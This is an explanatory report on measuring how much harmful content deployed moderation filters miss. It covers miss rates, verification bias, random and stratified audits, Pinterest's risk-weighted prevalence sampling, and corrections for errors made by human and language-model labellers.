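# Estimating How Much Harmful Content Deployed Filters Miss

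## What a filter's miss rate is and why it cannot be counted directly

A content filter is software that examines the material passing through an online service and picks out items that seem to break the service's rules. Social media companies run filters on posts, pictures and videos, and AI companies run them on chatbot requests and responses. There is far more material than people could review, so the filter decides most cases alone. It stops some harmless items and lets some harmful ones through. A *harmful item* is a post, message or AI exchange that breaks the written policy the filter is meant to enforce. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful item that the filter lets through, and the *miss rate* is the number of misses divided by the total number of harmful items.

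A company cannot look up its filter's miss rate in its records. Those records list an item as harmful only after a person or program has found it, and a miss is a harmful item that the filter did not find.

### From upload to decision

Ofcom's *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), which the UK communications regulator wrote after discussions with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, describes the usual moderation process. When a user submits an item, software compares it with databases of known banned material and blocks any copies. If there is no match, a classifier, a statistical model trained on past human decisions, scores how likely the item is to break a given policy. This scoring can happen shortly before or shortly after publication. Items that score above a threshold the service set in advance are flagged. Some services remove the highest-scoring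 items at once, as is common with spam, and send the other flagged items to a queue for human moderators to decide. Flagged items often stay visible while they wait. Items that score below the threshold pass, and nothing more happens to them unless a user complains.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, defended Facebook's high threshold for automatic removal, arguing that a lower one would affect people who describe or condemn hate speech. A miss rate therefore depends on the classifier, its threshold and the traffic it screens.

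### One filter, two descriptions

A hypothetical service handles 10,000,000 items in a month, of which 10,000 are harmful. Its filter flags 8,000 items, and 6,000 of those are harmful. By subtraction, the filter misses 4,000 harmful items, wrongly flags 2,000 harmless ones, and correctly passes the other 9,988,000.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
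| Passed | 4,000 | 9,988,000 | 9,992,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The basic rates all come from this table.

| Rate | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | 6,000 / 8,000 | 75% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that the filter flags | 6,000 / 10,000 | 60% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful items that the filter passes | 4,000 / 10,000 | 40% |
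| False omission rate | share of passed items that are harmful | 4,000 / 9,992,000 | about 0.04% |
| Accuracy | share of all items that the filter sorts correctly | 9,994,000 / 10,000,000 | 99.94% |

*Prevalence*, the share of all items that are harmful, is 0.1% before filtering. If the service removes everything the filter flags, prevalence among the remaining items equals the false omission rate, about 0.04%.

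A filter can be 99.94% accurate and still miss 40% of harmful items. Accuracy is high because nearly all traffic is harmless, and almost any filter correctly passes harmless items. On the same traffic, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.90% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed this effect by running a crude ten-keyword filter over 1.7 million real comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones.

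This matters legally because EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99 but a recall of 0.0015 for user content.

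The term "false negative rate" can be confusing because Wei and colleagues use it for the false omission rate, whereas textbooks generally use it for the miss rate. In the invented service, the two rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

The false omission rate and recall are still connected, and the connection explains much of why misses are hard to measure. With the same 6,000 correct flags, a filter with a false omission rate of 0.01% has missed about 1,000 items and has a recall of 86%. At 0.1%, it has missed about 10,000 and its recall is 38%. The false omission rates of a good filter and a poor one can differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is why sample size matters so much when auditors look for misses.

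### Why the recorded errors lie mostly on the flagged side

Moderators at the invented service know the top row of the table quite well, because they review the 8,000 flagged items and find that 2,000 are harmless. For the bottom row they have only the total. Ofcom explains that moderators typically see items that a classifier or a user has referred to them, and may never see an item that neither refers.

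Routine quality checks do not necessarily reveal the miss rate. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation study of moderation queues, describes validating classifiers by sending human labellers a sample of the content the classifiers had already flagged. Such a sample can be used to estimate precision but not recall. Appeals have a similar bias, because users have a reason to complain when their posts are removed but not when their harmful posts stay up. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide for practitioners, lists appeals as a cheap source of information about false positives in particular.

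Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. It arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination than people who test negative. Leaving out the unexamined people then makes the test look better at finding disease than it is. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a worked example in which a clinic scans 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cases among the 100 abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 normal scans (one eighth), so the scan caught 67 of 117 cases, a recall of 57%.

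The correction is sensitive to small changes in the number of cases found. Corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found two cases, and 87% if they had found one. The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. Reid, Lachs and Feinstein found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, according to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*.

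Content moderation violates that assumption badly, because people report what offends them and do not pick items at random. Suppose that users of the invented service report 1,000 of the passed items and that moderators judge 300 of them harmful. The company now knows of 6,300 harmful items, of which the filter caught 6,000, so its recall appears to be 95% when it is really 60%. Scaling up from the reports, as in the clinic, would give an estimate that is even further off. If the company assumed that 30% of all 9,992,000 passed items were harmful, it would conclude that the filter had missed about three million items, when it had missed 4,000.

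### What activity counts leave out

Platforms often publish apparent recall as the *proactive rate*, the share of their removals that they found before any user reported them. If the invented service removes the 6,000 items its filter caught and the 300 that users reported, its proactive rate is 6,000 out of 6,300, the same 95% as the apparent recall. If users grew tired of reporting and only 60 harmful items reached the moderators this way, the proactive rate would rise to 99%, even though the filter would still miss 4,000 items.

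Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech had passed 97% by October 2021, but Rosen conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes an internal document according to which the company deleted less than 5% of hate speech. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all hate speech.

Removal counts fail for a related reason. The number of harmful items removed is recall multiplied by the number of harmful items posted, so the count alone does not determine recall. The 6,000 correct flags are 60% of 10,000 harmful items, but the top row of the table would be the same if they were 99% of about 6,060 or 10% of 60,000. The flag rate, here 0.08% of all items, has the same problem and also mixes right and wrong flags.

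Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, gives the example of Meta, whose actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Users might have posted more of it, the filters might have improved, or they might have begun to block innocent material. Successful appeals also more than doubled, which suggests at least some wrongful blocking. These counts don't measure how much prohibited material stayed up. Davy compares the gap to the "dark figure" in criminology, the unreported crimes that official statistics omit. Platforms arguably have less excuse for the gap than criminologists, who have to survey victims, because a platform already holds every item and could sample them.

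### Three ways to lack a ground truth

Engineers often say they have no ground truth for passed items, meaning no correct answers to check the filter against. The phrase can refer to three different problems.

Often, a filter's misses cannot be counted directly only because nobody has labelled the items it passed. At half a minute each, labelling the 9,992,000 passed items would take about 83,000 hours, or some forty years of full-time work for one person. A few services do have people check everything before publication; Ofcom names PornHub and the children's app Lego Life. The others lack the labour to do this, but they can estimate the miss rate by labelling a sample.

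More labour does not settle the cases on which competent reviewers disagree. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets, and report that human annotators agree only moderately at the boundary between hateful and other speech. Somebody then has to lay down a rule. In the news-site comments that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people judged each comment, and a comment counted as toxic if half of them called it so. That rule makes 5.9% of the comments toxic. When Wei and colleagues moved the cut-off, prevalence moved with it, though no comment and no vote had changed. The number of misses depends on the rule in the same way, so a miss rate has a definite value only once someone has fixed how to resolve disagreements. (Labellers also make plain mistakes, which call for corrections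 of their own.)

Some harm is not contained in any single item. Ofcom mentions coordinated inauthentic behaviour, where the offence lies in how accounts act together, and harassment, where the judgement depends on context. "Saw you at the station today" could be a pleasant message from a friend, but it is frightening if it comes from a stalker. Labellers who see only those words will all mark them harmless, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is right. Sampling more single items doesn't help, because the labellers would have to judge conversations, accounts or whole campaigns. The invented service's 10,000 harmful items leave out this kind of harm, since they include only items that a reviewer could recognise as harmful on their own.

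### Coverage, and what to count

A miss rate also depends on which traffic is counted. *Coverage* is the part of all traffic to which a filter, or an estimate, applies. Suppose the invented service carries another 2,000,000 items in languages that its filter cannot process, and 5,000 of them are harmful. The filter's recall is still 60% within its coverage, but across the whole service it catches only 6,000 of the 15,000 harmful items, or 40%.

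Such gaps are common. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reported from leaked documents that incitement in India and Myanmar often got past the company because it lacked moderators who spoke the local languages. Private messages are another common gap, since services may handle them differently from public posts. An estimate can also cover less than the filter it describes. For example, Trujillo and colleagues found that X published performance figures for 7 of the EU's 24 official languages.

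Counting items also treats a post that nobody opened like one that a million people saw. Suppose 3,990 of the 4,000 missed items drew 10 views each and the other ten drew 40,000 each. If the filter had caught those ten as well, recall would have risen only from 60% to 60.1%, but views of missed harmful items would have fallen by 91%. For this reason, several platforms publish prevalence as a share of views. However, this share does not measure the same thing as recall. It includes views that an item collected before the filter caught it, and a company can lower it by showing doubtful posts to fewer people without detecting any more of them. When one reader is enough to cause harm, as with usable instructions for a weapon, the count of items may be the better guide.

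When the 4,000 is unknown, it can be estimated from four kinds of evidence. In a human audit, people label a random sample of items, including ones the filter passed, and scale up the share they find harmful. A classifier comparison runs several classifiers on the same items and infers their errors from how they agree and disagree. Capture-recapture takes two or more lists of detected items, such as filter flags and user reports, and uses their overlap to estimate how many items are on none of the lists. With planted items and red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful material past the filter, the testers already know which items are harmful and can count how many get through.

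## Human audits of random samples

The most direct way to estimate the 4,000 misses is to have people judge a random sample of passed items and scale up the result. Suppose the invented service samples 240,000 of its 9,992,000 passed items, and its labellers find 96 that break the policy. The false omission rate is then 96 / 240,000, or 0.04%. Multiplying this rate by 9,992,000 gives about 4,000 misses. The filter caught 6,000 harmful items, so the miss rate is 4,000 / (4,000 + 6,000), or 40%.

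The last step uses the 6,000 correct flags, which this service knows from its moderators' reviews. A service that removes its highest-scoring items without review must also audit a sample of its removals. This second audit is the easier one because harmful items are common among removals. At a precision of 75%, 400 labels give a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The auditor should sample from the log of the filter's decisions, not from the content still online. By the end of the month, moderators at the hypothetical service have removed 300 missed items that users reported. A sample of what remains would leave those items out and give an estimate of 3,700 misses and a miss rate of 38%. It would also leave out posts that their authors have deleted.

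The auditor can scale up from the sample because it is a *probability sample*, meaning that every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The estimate is *unbiased*, which means that its average over all the samples the auditor could have drawn equals the true value. The estimate from any single sample can still be far off, and how far depends mostly on how many harmful items the sample contains.

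### How many labels a random sample takes

Write p for the false omission rate and n for the number of labels. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n), and about 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of p. Wei and colleagues set the target that the estimate should be within 20% of p with 95% probability. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.2p and solving for n gives

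n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

For the invented service, where p is 0.04%, the formula gives about 240,000. It assumes that the sample is a small part of the traffic, but correcting for the finite number of passed items lowers the figure only to about 234,000. The first three rows below are Wei and colleagues' calculations for other values of p.

| Share of passed items that are harmful | Labels for a 20% margin | Labels for a 10% margin |
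|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |
| 0.04% (invented service) | about 240,000 | about 960,000 |

When p is small, 1 − p is nearly 1, so for a 20% margin, n × p, the number of harmful items the auditor can expect to find, is about 96. This number stays about the same however rare the harm is, but rarer harm means people have to read more harmless items.

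Auditing a single month takes 240,000 labels, which at half a minute each is 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. Short comments go faster. An annotator who worked for Wei and colleagues labeled about 600 Reddit comments an hour, and at that pace the audit would take 400 hours. But it would produce only one overall miss rate. A service that wanted a separate rate for each of 24 languages, with the same margin of error, would need to find about 96 harmful items in each language, which at this prevalence would take several million labels.

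The margin on the miss rate is proportionally narrower than the margin on the number of misses, because misses also appear in the denominator. If the audit puts the misses between 3,200 and 4,800, the miss rate is between 35% and 44%. That range is precise enough for many purposes, such as showing a regulator that the filter lets through a large minority of harmful items, but too wide to show whether last month's update improved the rate by two points.

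### Samples with nothing harmful in them

When harm is rare, smaller samples often contain no harmful items. If the invented service labelled 1,000 passed items, it would expect to find 0.4 harmful ones, and two times in three it would find none. The standard error formula would then give zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the filter misses nothing.

If a random sample of n passed items contains no harmful ones, the *rule of three* puts the false omission rate, the share of passed items that are harmful, at no more than about 3/n with 95% confidence. If that share is p, the chance that n random draws contain no harmful item is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is at least 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

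If 1,000 items are labeled and none is harmful, the bound is 0.3%, or about 30,000 misses among 9,992,000 items, so the audit is compatible with any recall above 17%. To show that recall is at least 90%, the service would have to bound the misses at 667, which requires labeling about 45,000 items and finding none harmful. A filter with exactly 90% recall would pass that test only one time in twenty.

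Finding one more harmful item in the sample changes the result just as abruptly. With 1,000 labels, each harmful item found represents 9,992 missed items, so the service can only estimate 0 misses, 9,992, 19,984 and so on. These estimates give recalls of 100%, 38% and 23%, so a sample of this size cannot produce the true recall of 60%.

### Dividing the traffic by risk

Auditors can save labels because misses are not spread evenly over the traffic. In *stratified sampling*, the auditor uses a classifier's risk scores to divide the passed items into groups called *strata*, draws a random sample from each, and then combines the results according to the size of each stratum. If stratum h holds N_h of the N passed items, and a share p_h of the n_h labelled items from it is harmful, the estimate is

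p = Σ (N_h / N) × p_h

and its variance, the square of the standard error, is

Σ (N_h / N)² × (1 − n_h / N_h) × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

The factor 1 − n_h / N_h accounts for the part of the stratum that people have already labelled. (Wei and colleagues print this factor squared, whereas the standard formula has it once. It is close to 1 in a large stratum, so the difference rarely matters.)

The risk scores affect only which items people review, and the reviewers judge whether each item is harmful. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

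*Neyman allocation* minimizes the variance for a fixed number of labels. It gives each stratum labels in proportion to N_h × σ_h, where σ_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)) measures how mixed the stratum is. A stratum therefore gets more labels if it is larger or if harmful and harmless items are both common in it.

If a classifier ranks the invented service's passed items by risk, and the riskiest 1% contain 3,000 of the 4,000 misses, a sample with Neyman allocation requires about 81,000 labels for a 20% margin. That is a third of what a simple random sample requires.

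| | Riskiest 1% | Remaining 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 99,920 | 9,892,080 |
| Misses | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Share harmful | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| σ | 0.171 | 0.010 |
| Labels | about 11,900 | about 69,500 |
| Expected finds | 358 | 7 |
| Misses that each find stands for | 8 | 142 |

About 85% of the labels still go to the 9.9 million low-scoring items, nearly all of which are harmless. With so many items, a tiny error in the estimated rate of harmful content becomes a large error in the estimated number of misses.

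If all 4,000 misses lay in the riskiest 1%, and the auditor knew it, about 2,300 labels would be enough. The other 79,000 labels are needed because the classifier ranked 1,000 of the misses as safe. The auditor cannot assume that there are few such misses, and by the rule of three, showing that the other 99% holds fewer than 400 would take about 74,000 labels from that group, with no misses found among them.

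If the service forms the strata from the filter's own scores, the harmful items that the filter scored as harmless land in the bulk, where finding them takes the most human review. A classifier with different weaknesses may place some of them in a higher-scoring stratum.

A smaller audit would also give an unreliable estimate for the bulk. With 2,000 labels, half for each stratum, the auditor would find about 30 harmful items in the riskiest 1% and correctly estimate 3,000 misses there. In nine audits out of ten, the 1,000 labels from the bulk would include no harmful items, and the auditor would estimate 3,000 misses in total and a recall of 67%. Most of the remaining audits would find one harmful item in the bulk. That item would represent 9,892 others, raising the estimate to about 12,900 misses and lowering the estimated recall to 32%.

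The method is still unbiased, since the occasional large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. But a company that runs one small audit will most likely underestimate how much its filter misses. The variance formula won't reveal the problem, because a stratum with no finds adds nothing to the calculated variance. Applying the rule of three to the bulk alone would give an upper bound of nearly 30,000 more misses, despite those 1,000 clean labels.

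### Two tests on real comments

Wei and colleagues tried stratified sampling on the news-site comments described earlier, where their keyword filter had a recall of 33%. Of the comments the filter passed, 4.1% were toxic, and they aimed to estimate this share to within 20%. All the comments already had labels, so the researchers could simulate an audit by hiding the labels and revealing them one at a time as needed.

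A simple random sample took 2,247 labels. For the stratified version, Wei and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model, to predict toxicity and divided the comments into eight equal-sized strata by its scores. Neyman allocation requires σ_h, which an auditor does not know beforehand, so they labelled a pilot sample of 50 comments in each stratum and used the results to allocate the rest. This reduced the average to about 940 labels. With a much simpler model based only on individual words, the average was about 1,240. Either way, the interval for the filter's recall ran from 29% to 38%.

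The number of labels saved depended on the design. With poorly chosen strata and equal numbers of labels in each, the method did no better than simple random sampling. With too many strata, the pilot samples used more labels than they saved. If the auditor had known the best strata and the best allocation in advance, 353 labels would have been enough.

These counts exclude the labels used to train the classifier, which came from a separate set of 100,000 comments. A platform may already have such data in its past moderation decisions. A bigger difficulty is that toxic comments were about a hundred times as common here as misses are in the invented service. A pilot of 50 items from that service's bulk would contain a harmful one in only about one of every 200 audits, so it would provide almost no information about σ_h there. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary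 harmless item to each pilot, because otherwise a stratum whose pilot contained no harmful items would receive no further labels. They also repeated the experiment with a stricter definition of toxicity, which made toxic comments rarer. Larger pilots then helped, but more strata made the results worse because each stratum had too few pilot labels.

For a test on a live platform, Wei and colleagues studied personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 visible comments from each, labelled 400 of them across eight strata, and combined the estimated number of missed attacks with the number of comments that moderators or software had removed.

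| Subreddit | Visible comments that are personal attacks | Comments removed | Recall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% |

The recalls are upper bounds because the records of removed comments were incomplete. Wei and colleagues could not check why a comment had been removed, so they counted every removal as a correctly caught personal attack. This overstates recall in r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off topic. If only one in ten removals there was a personal attack, recall would be about 34%. The figures also describe moderation as a whole, because the data did not separate removals by software from those by people.

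The published intervals understate the sampling error. With 400 labels per subreddit, the 1.50% for r/legaladvice is based on six personal attacks. Wei and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%, a relative margin of 17%, but this contradicts their own calculation that a 20% margin there would take about 5,000 labels. If the 400 labels are treated as a simple random sample, six attacks are compatible with a share of about 0.6% to 3.2%, which puts the upper bound on recall between 70% and 93%. An error of that size cannot explain the gap between r/politics and r/legaladvice, but off-topic removals might explain a good part of it.

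### Weighting by views and risk

An auditor can give every item its own chance of selection instead of dividing items into a few strata. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which has run daily for over a year at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. For each policy, it estimates prevalence as the share of the day's views that went to violating content.

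Each item that anyone saw that day receives a sampling weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is its number of views and s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety classifiers. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk count, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance of selection above zero. New items that have no score yet receive a substitute, such as the day's median, so that they stay in the running. An item's probability p of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights.

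A sample drawn this way contains far too much risky material, and the estimator corrects for that by *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/p. With Y equal to 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one, estimated prevalence is

Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

where both sums run over the sampled items. With Pinterest's settings, p is nearly proportional to C × s, so C / p is nearly proportional to 1/s. A sampled item with a risk score of 0.01 therefore counts about ninety times as much as one with a score of 0.9. The over-sampling and the down-weighting cancel, and the estimate stays centred on the true prevalence whatever the quality of the scores. (Strictly, the estimator is a ratio of two estimates and has a slight bias, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

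Over a year of daily runs, Dobi and colleagues compared this design with sampling by views alone. For the same number of labels, its samples contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many harmful items in three unnamed policy areas.

This does not mean that Pinterest needs 6 to 11 times fewer labels, as the two strata of the invented service show. If the auditor ignores views and gives every item in the riskiest 1% a score of 0.3 and every other item a score of 0.01, about 2,300 of 10,000 weighted draws fall in the riskiest 1%. The auditor finds about 70 harmful items, compared with 4 in a simple random sample of the same size. But nearly all the extra finds come from the riskiest 1%, which already took few labels to measure. A find in the other 99% turns up in roughly every other audit and still represents about 1,290 misses. The standard error falls from 50% of the true number of misses to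 30%. A simple random sample of about 28,000 items would give the same standard error, so finding eighteen times as many harmful items improves the estimate less than labeling three times as many items would.

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were harmful, and drew samples of 10,000. Adding risk scores to the sampling weights raised the harmful share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, about as much as labeling 3.4 times as many items would have. However, the simulated scores were good, and few harmful items had very low ones. For the real system, Dobi and colleagues report the increase in harmful items found but not the change in interval width.

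Weighting can also backfire. When Dobi and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 4 in the same simulation, so that sampling favored high-scoring items much more strongly, a fifth of the sample was harmful, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide because a few low-scoring items with very large weights dominated every estimate. Statisticians express this loss of precision as an *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative. At γ = 4, it was about 1% of the actual sample. They therefore recommend the smallest γ that brings in enough harmful items.

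Risk scores also become less accurate as content changes. To simulate this, Dobi and colleagues made the scores worse at separating harmful from harmless items without changing the items. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the interval widened by 27% under moderate drift and by 63% under severe drift, because fewer harmful items entered the sample. The effective sample size barely changed, so an engineer monitoring only that number would have missed the problem. Pinterest also monitors the count of harmful items.

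Pinterest uses a language model to label its samples and has people check the labels for mistakes, so it can afford 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. With that many labels, the company can detect week-to-week changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5%, if the daily errors are independent. When violations are very rare, a single widely seen item can still shift one day's estimate, so the system flags days when a few heavily weighted items dominate. The company can also break down the same day's sample by country or by the part of the app where people saw the item, though each breakdown rests on fewer violations.

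Like any prevalence figure, Pinterest's is not a miss rate. Views would be an awkward unit for a miss rate, because items that the filter blocks before publication have no views. To estimate a miss rate by number of items, a service could apply the same sampling method to its log of passed items, setting ν to 0 and weighting each sampled item by 1/p alone.

### Searches that find misses but give no rate

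An auditor who wants examples of misses, to retrain a filter or to show that it has a gap, doesn't need a probability sample and can find them faster by looking where they are likely. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. From a collection of 1.14 billion posts, the researchers took 1,000 that the platform's moderation service had labelled, then selected the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to them in meaning. They judged these unlabelled posts by hand and found that 34.6% broke Bluesky's policy.

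The search found about 346 misses, which shows that the platform overlooks posts much like those it catches. But 34.6% is not a false omission rate, because the search gave almost every unlabelled post on Bluesky no chance of selection. Scaling it up would be the same mistake as scaling up from user reports. The percentage also depends on the length of the list. With the same filter, the 10,000 most similar posts would probably contain a smaller share of harmful ones than the first 1,000.

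Majumdar and colleagues also drew 1,000 posts uniformly at random, and 2.7% of those were harmful. Bluesky's labels cover adult content as well as threats and intolerance, which helps explain the high figure. This sample does allow an estimate of the platform's recall, which they put at 12%. But the platform had caught only about three of the roughly 27 harmful posts in the sample, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 29%. The paper also gives two figures for the share of these random posts that the platform had flagged, 0.6% in one place and 0.3% in another. The 12% recall fits the lower figure. If the platform had caught six harmful posts instead of three, its recall would be about 22%.

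A search for missed items sets an upper limit on recall. If the invented service's filter caught 6,000 harmful items and staff searched and found 500 that it missed, there were at least 6,500 harmful items, so recall was at most 92%. Staff could also use the search in a proper estimate by treating the items they checked as a separate stratum. Because they labelled every item in that stratum, they would know exactly how many misses it contained, apart from labelling mistakes, and would need a random sample only from the remaining items.

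AI companies have the same choice between finding cases and estimating a rate when they examine conversations with their models. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI presents a method called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). It combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, simple models that estimate a probability from numerical features, "to identify high-value data for evaluation".

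As OpenAI describes it, LASER is a search, despite the word "sampling" in its name. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* explains, for rare model outputs, the extra step needed to estimate a rate. In *importance sampling*, researchers draw from a distribution in which the rare event is much more likely, then reweight the draws to get an unbiased estimate for the original distribution. Pinterest's system takes both steps. OpenAI's summary of LASER mentions no selection probabilities, reweighting or estimated rate, so it gives no grounds for treating the share of harmful conversations LASER finds as the share in ordinary traffic.

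## Errors in the labels and corrections for them

The audits described so far treated every label as correct. But human and language-model labellers both make mistakes, and random sampling does not remove those mistakes. When harmful items are rare, even a low labelling error rate can more than triple the estimated number of misses.

### How a labeller's mistakes reach the estimate

A labeller's *sensitivity*, r, is the share of harmful items that the labeller marks as harmful. The *false positive rate*, f, is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks as harmful. Both kinds of item contribute to the measured rate:

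measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the invented service's labeller has r = 0.9 and f = 0.1%. If this labeller checked all 9,992,000 passed items, it would mark 3,600 of the 4,000 misses as harmful, along with 9,988 harmless items. The service would count 13,588 apparent misses and measure a false omission rate of 0.136% instead of 0.04%. Even if it knew exactly how many of its flags were correct (6,000), the filter's recall would appear to be 31% instead of 60%. A random sample would give the same wrong estimates on average, and a larger sample would reduce their random error but not this bias.

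Harmless items outnumber misses by about 2,500 to 1 here, so f affects the estimate far more than r does. If the labeller's sensitivity r fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the apparent misses would drop only to about 12,000. If f doubled to 0.2%, they would rise to about 23,600. In their analysis of Pinterest's system, Dobi and colleagues give the relative error as f / (true rate) − (1 − r + f). Only the first term depends on the true rate, and it grows without limit as harm becomes rarer.

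The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate is f / (1 − r + f), which is about 1% for this labeller. Above that rate, the labeller undercounts misses and makes the filter look better than it is, while below it the labeller overcounts them and makes the filter look worse. In the news-site comments that Wei and colleagues used, 4.1% of the passed comments were toxic, and the same labeller would underestimate that rate by about 8%.

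### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

For the invented service, this is (0.136% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.04%. The correction is exact when the auditor knows r and f exactly. But the numerator is the difference between two similar numbers, so a slight error in f changes the result a lot.

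| Value of f that the auditor assumes | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | about 6,200 | 49% |
| 0.10% (correct) | 4,000 | 60% |
| 0.12% | about 1,800 | 77% |
| 0.14% | below zero | none |

The auditor would need about 740,000 harmless items with known labels to tell these values of f apart well enough to keep the error from f alone within 20% of the number of misses. That is about three times the 240,000 correct labels that would have been enough to measure the misses directly.

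Dobi and colleagues find the same imbalance in their variance formula, so they plan their validation samples around the harmless items. They normally publish the uncorrected figure, but apply the correction when f exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the invented service, f is nearly three quarters of the measured rate.

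A cheaper remedy is to have experts recheck only the items that the labeller marked as harmful. In an audit of 240,000 items, the labeller would mark about 326, and the experts would confirm about 86 of those. Scaling up gives an estimate of 3,600 misses and a recall of 62.5%. The remaining error comes from the 10% of misses that the labeller overlooked. When its prevalence figure jumps, Pinterest similarly relabels the same sample and sends the positives that most affect the estimate to policy specialists.

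Corrections of this kind can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a language model to 2,977 UK police incident logs to find signs of vulnerability. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. Using human reviews to correct for the model's errors lowered the estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.7% to 6.5%.

### How good the labellers are

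Pinterest tests its labellers on a *gold set*, items whose labels policy specialists have agreed on. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability (how far labellers agree with one another) from correctness (how far they agree with the gold set). They measure reliability by Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Labellers with high reliability and low correctness share a misunderstanding of the policy, and hiring more of them would not help.

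Dobi and colleagues compared several labellers with one trained reviewer who was not a policy specialist. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, for two unnamed policy areas.

| Labeller | Sensitivity, area A | False positive rate, area A | Sensitivity, area B | False positive rate, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
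| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

A panel of models therefore did about as well as one human reviewer in area B, and in area A it had somewhat lower sensitivity but fewer false positives. The prompt also affects these error rates. In Tian and colleagues' earlier tests on adult content, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt tuned for balance had a sensitivity 22.5 points above the single reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher. Without correction, such a labeller would be useless for measuring rare harm, so Pinterest tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

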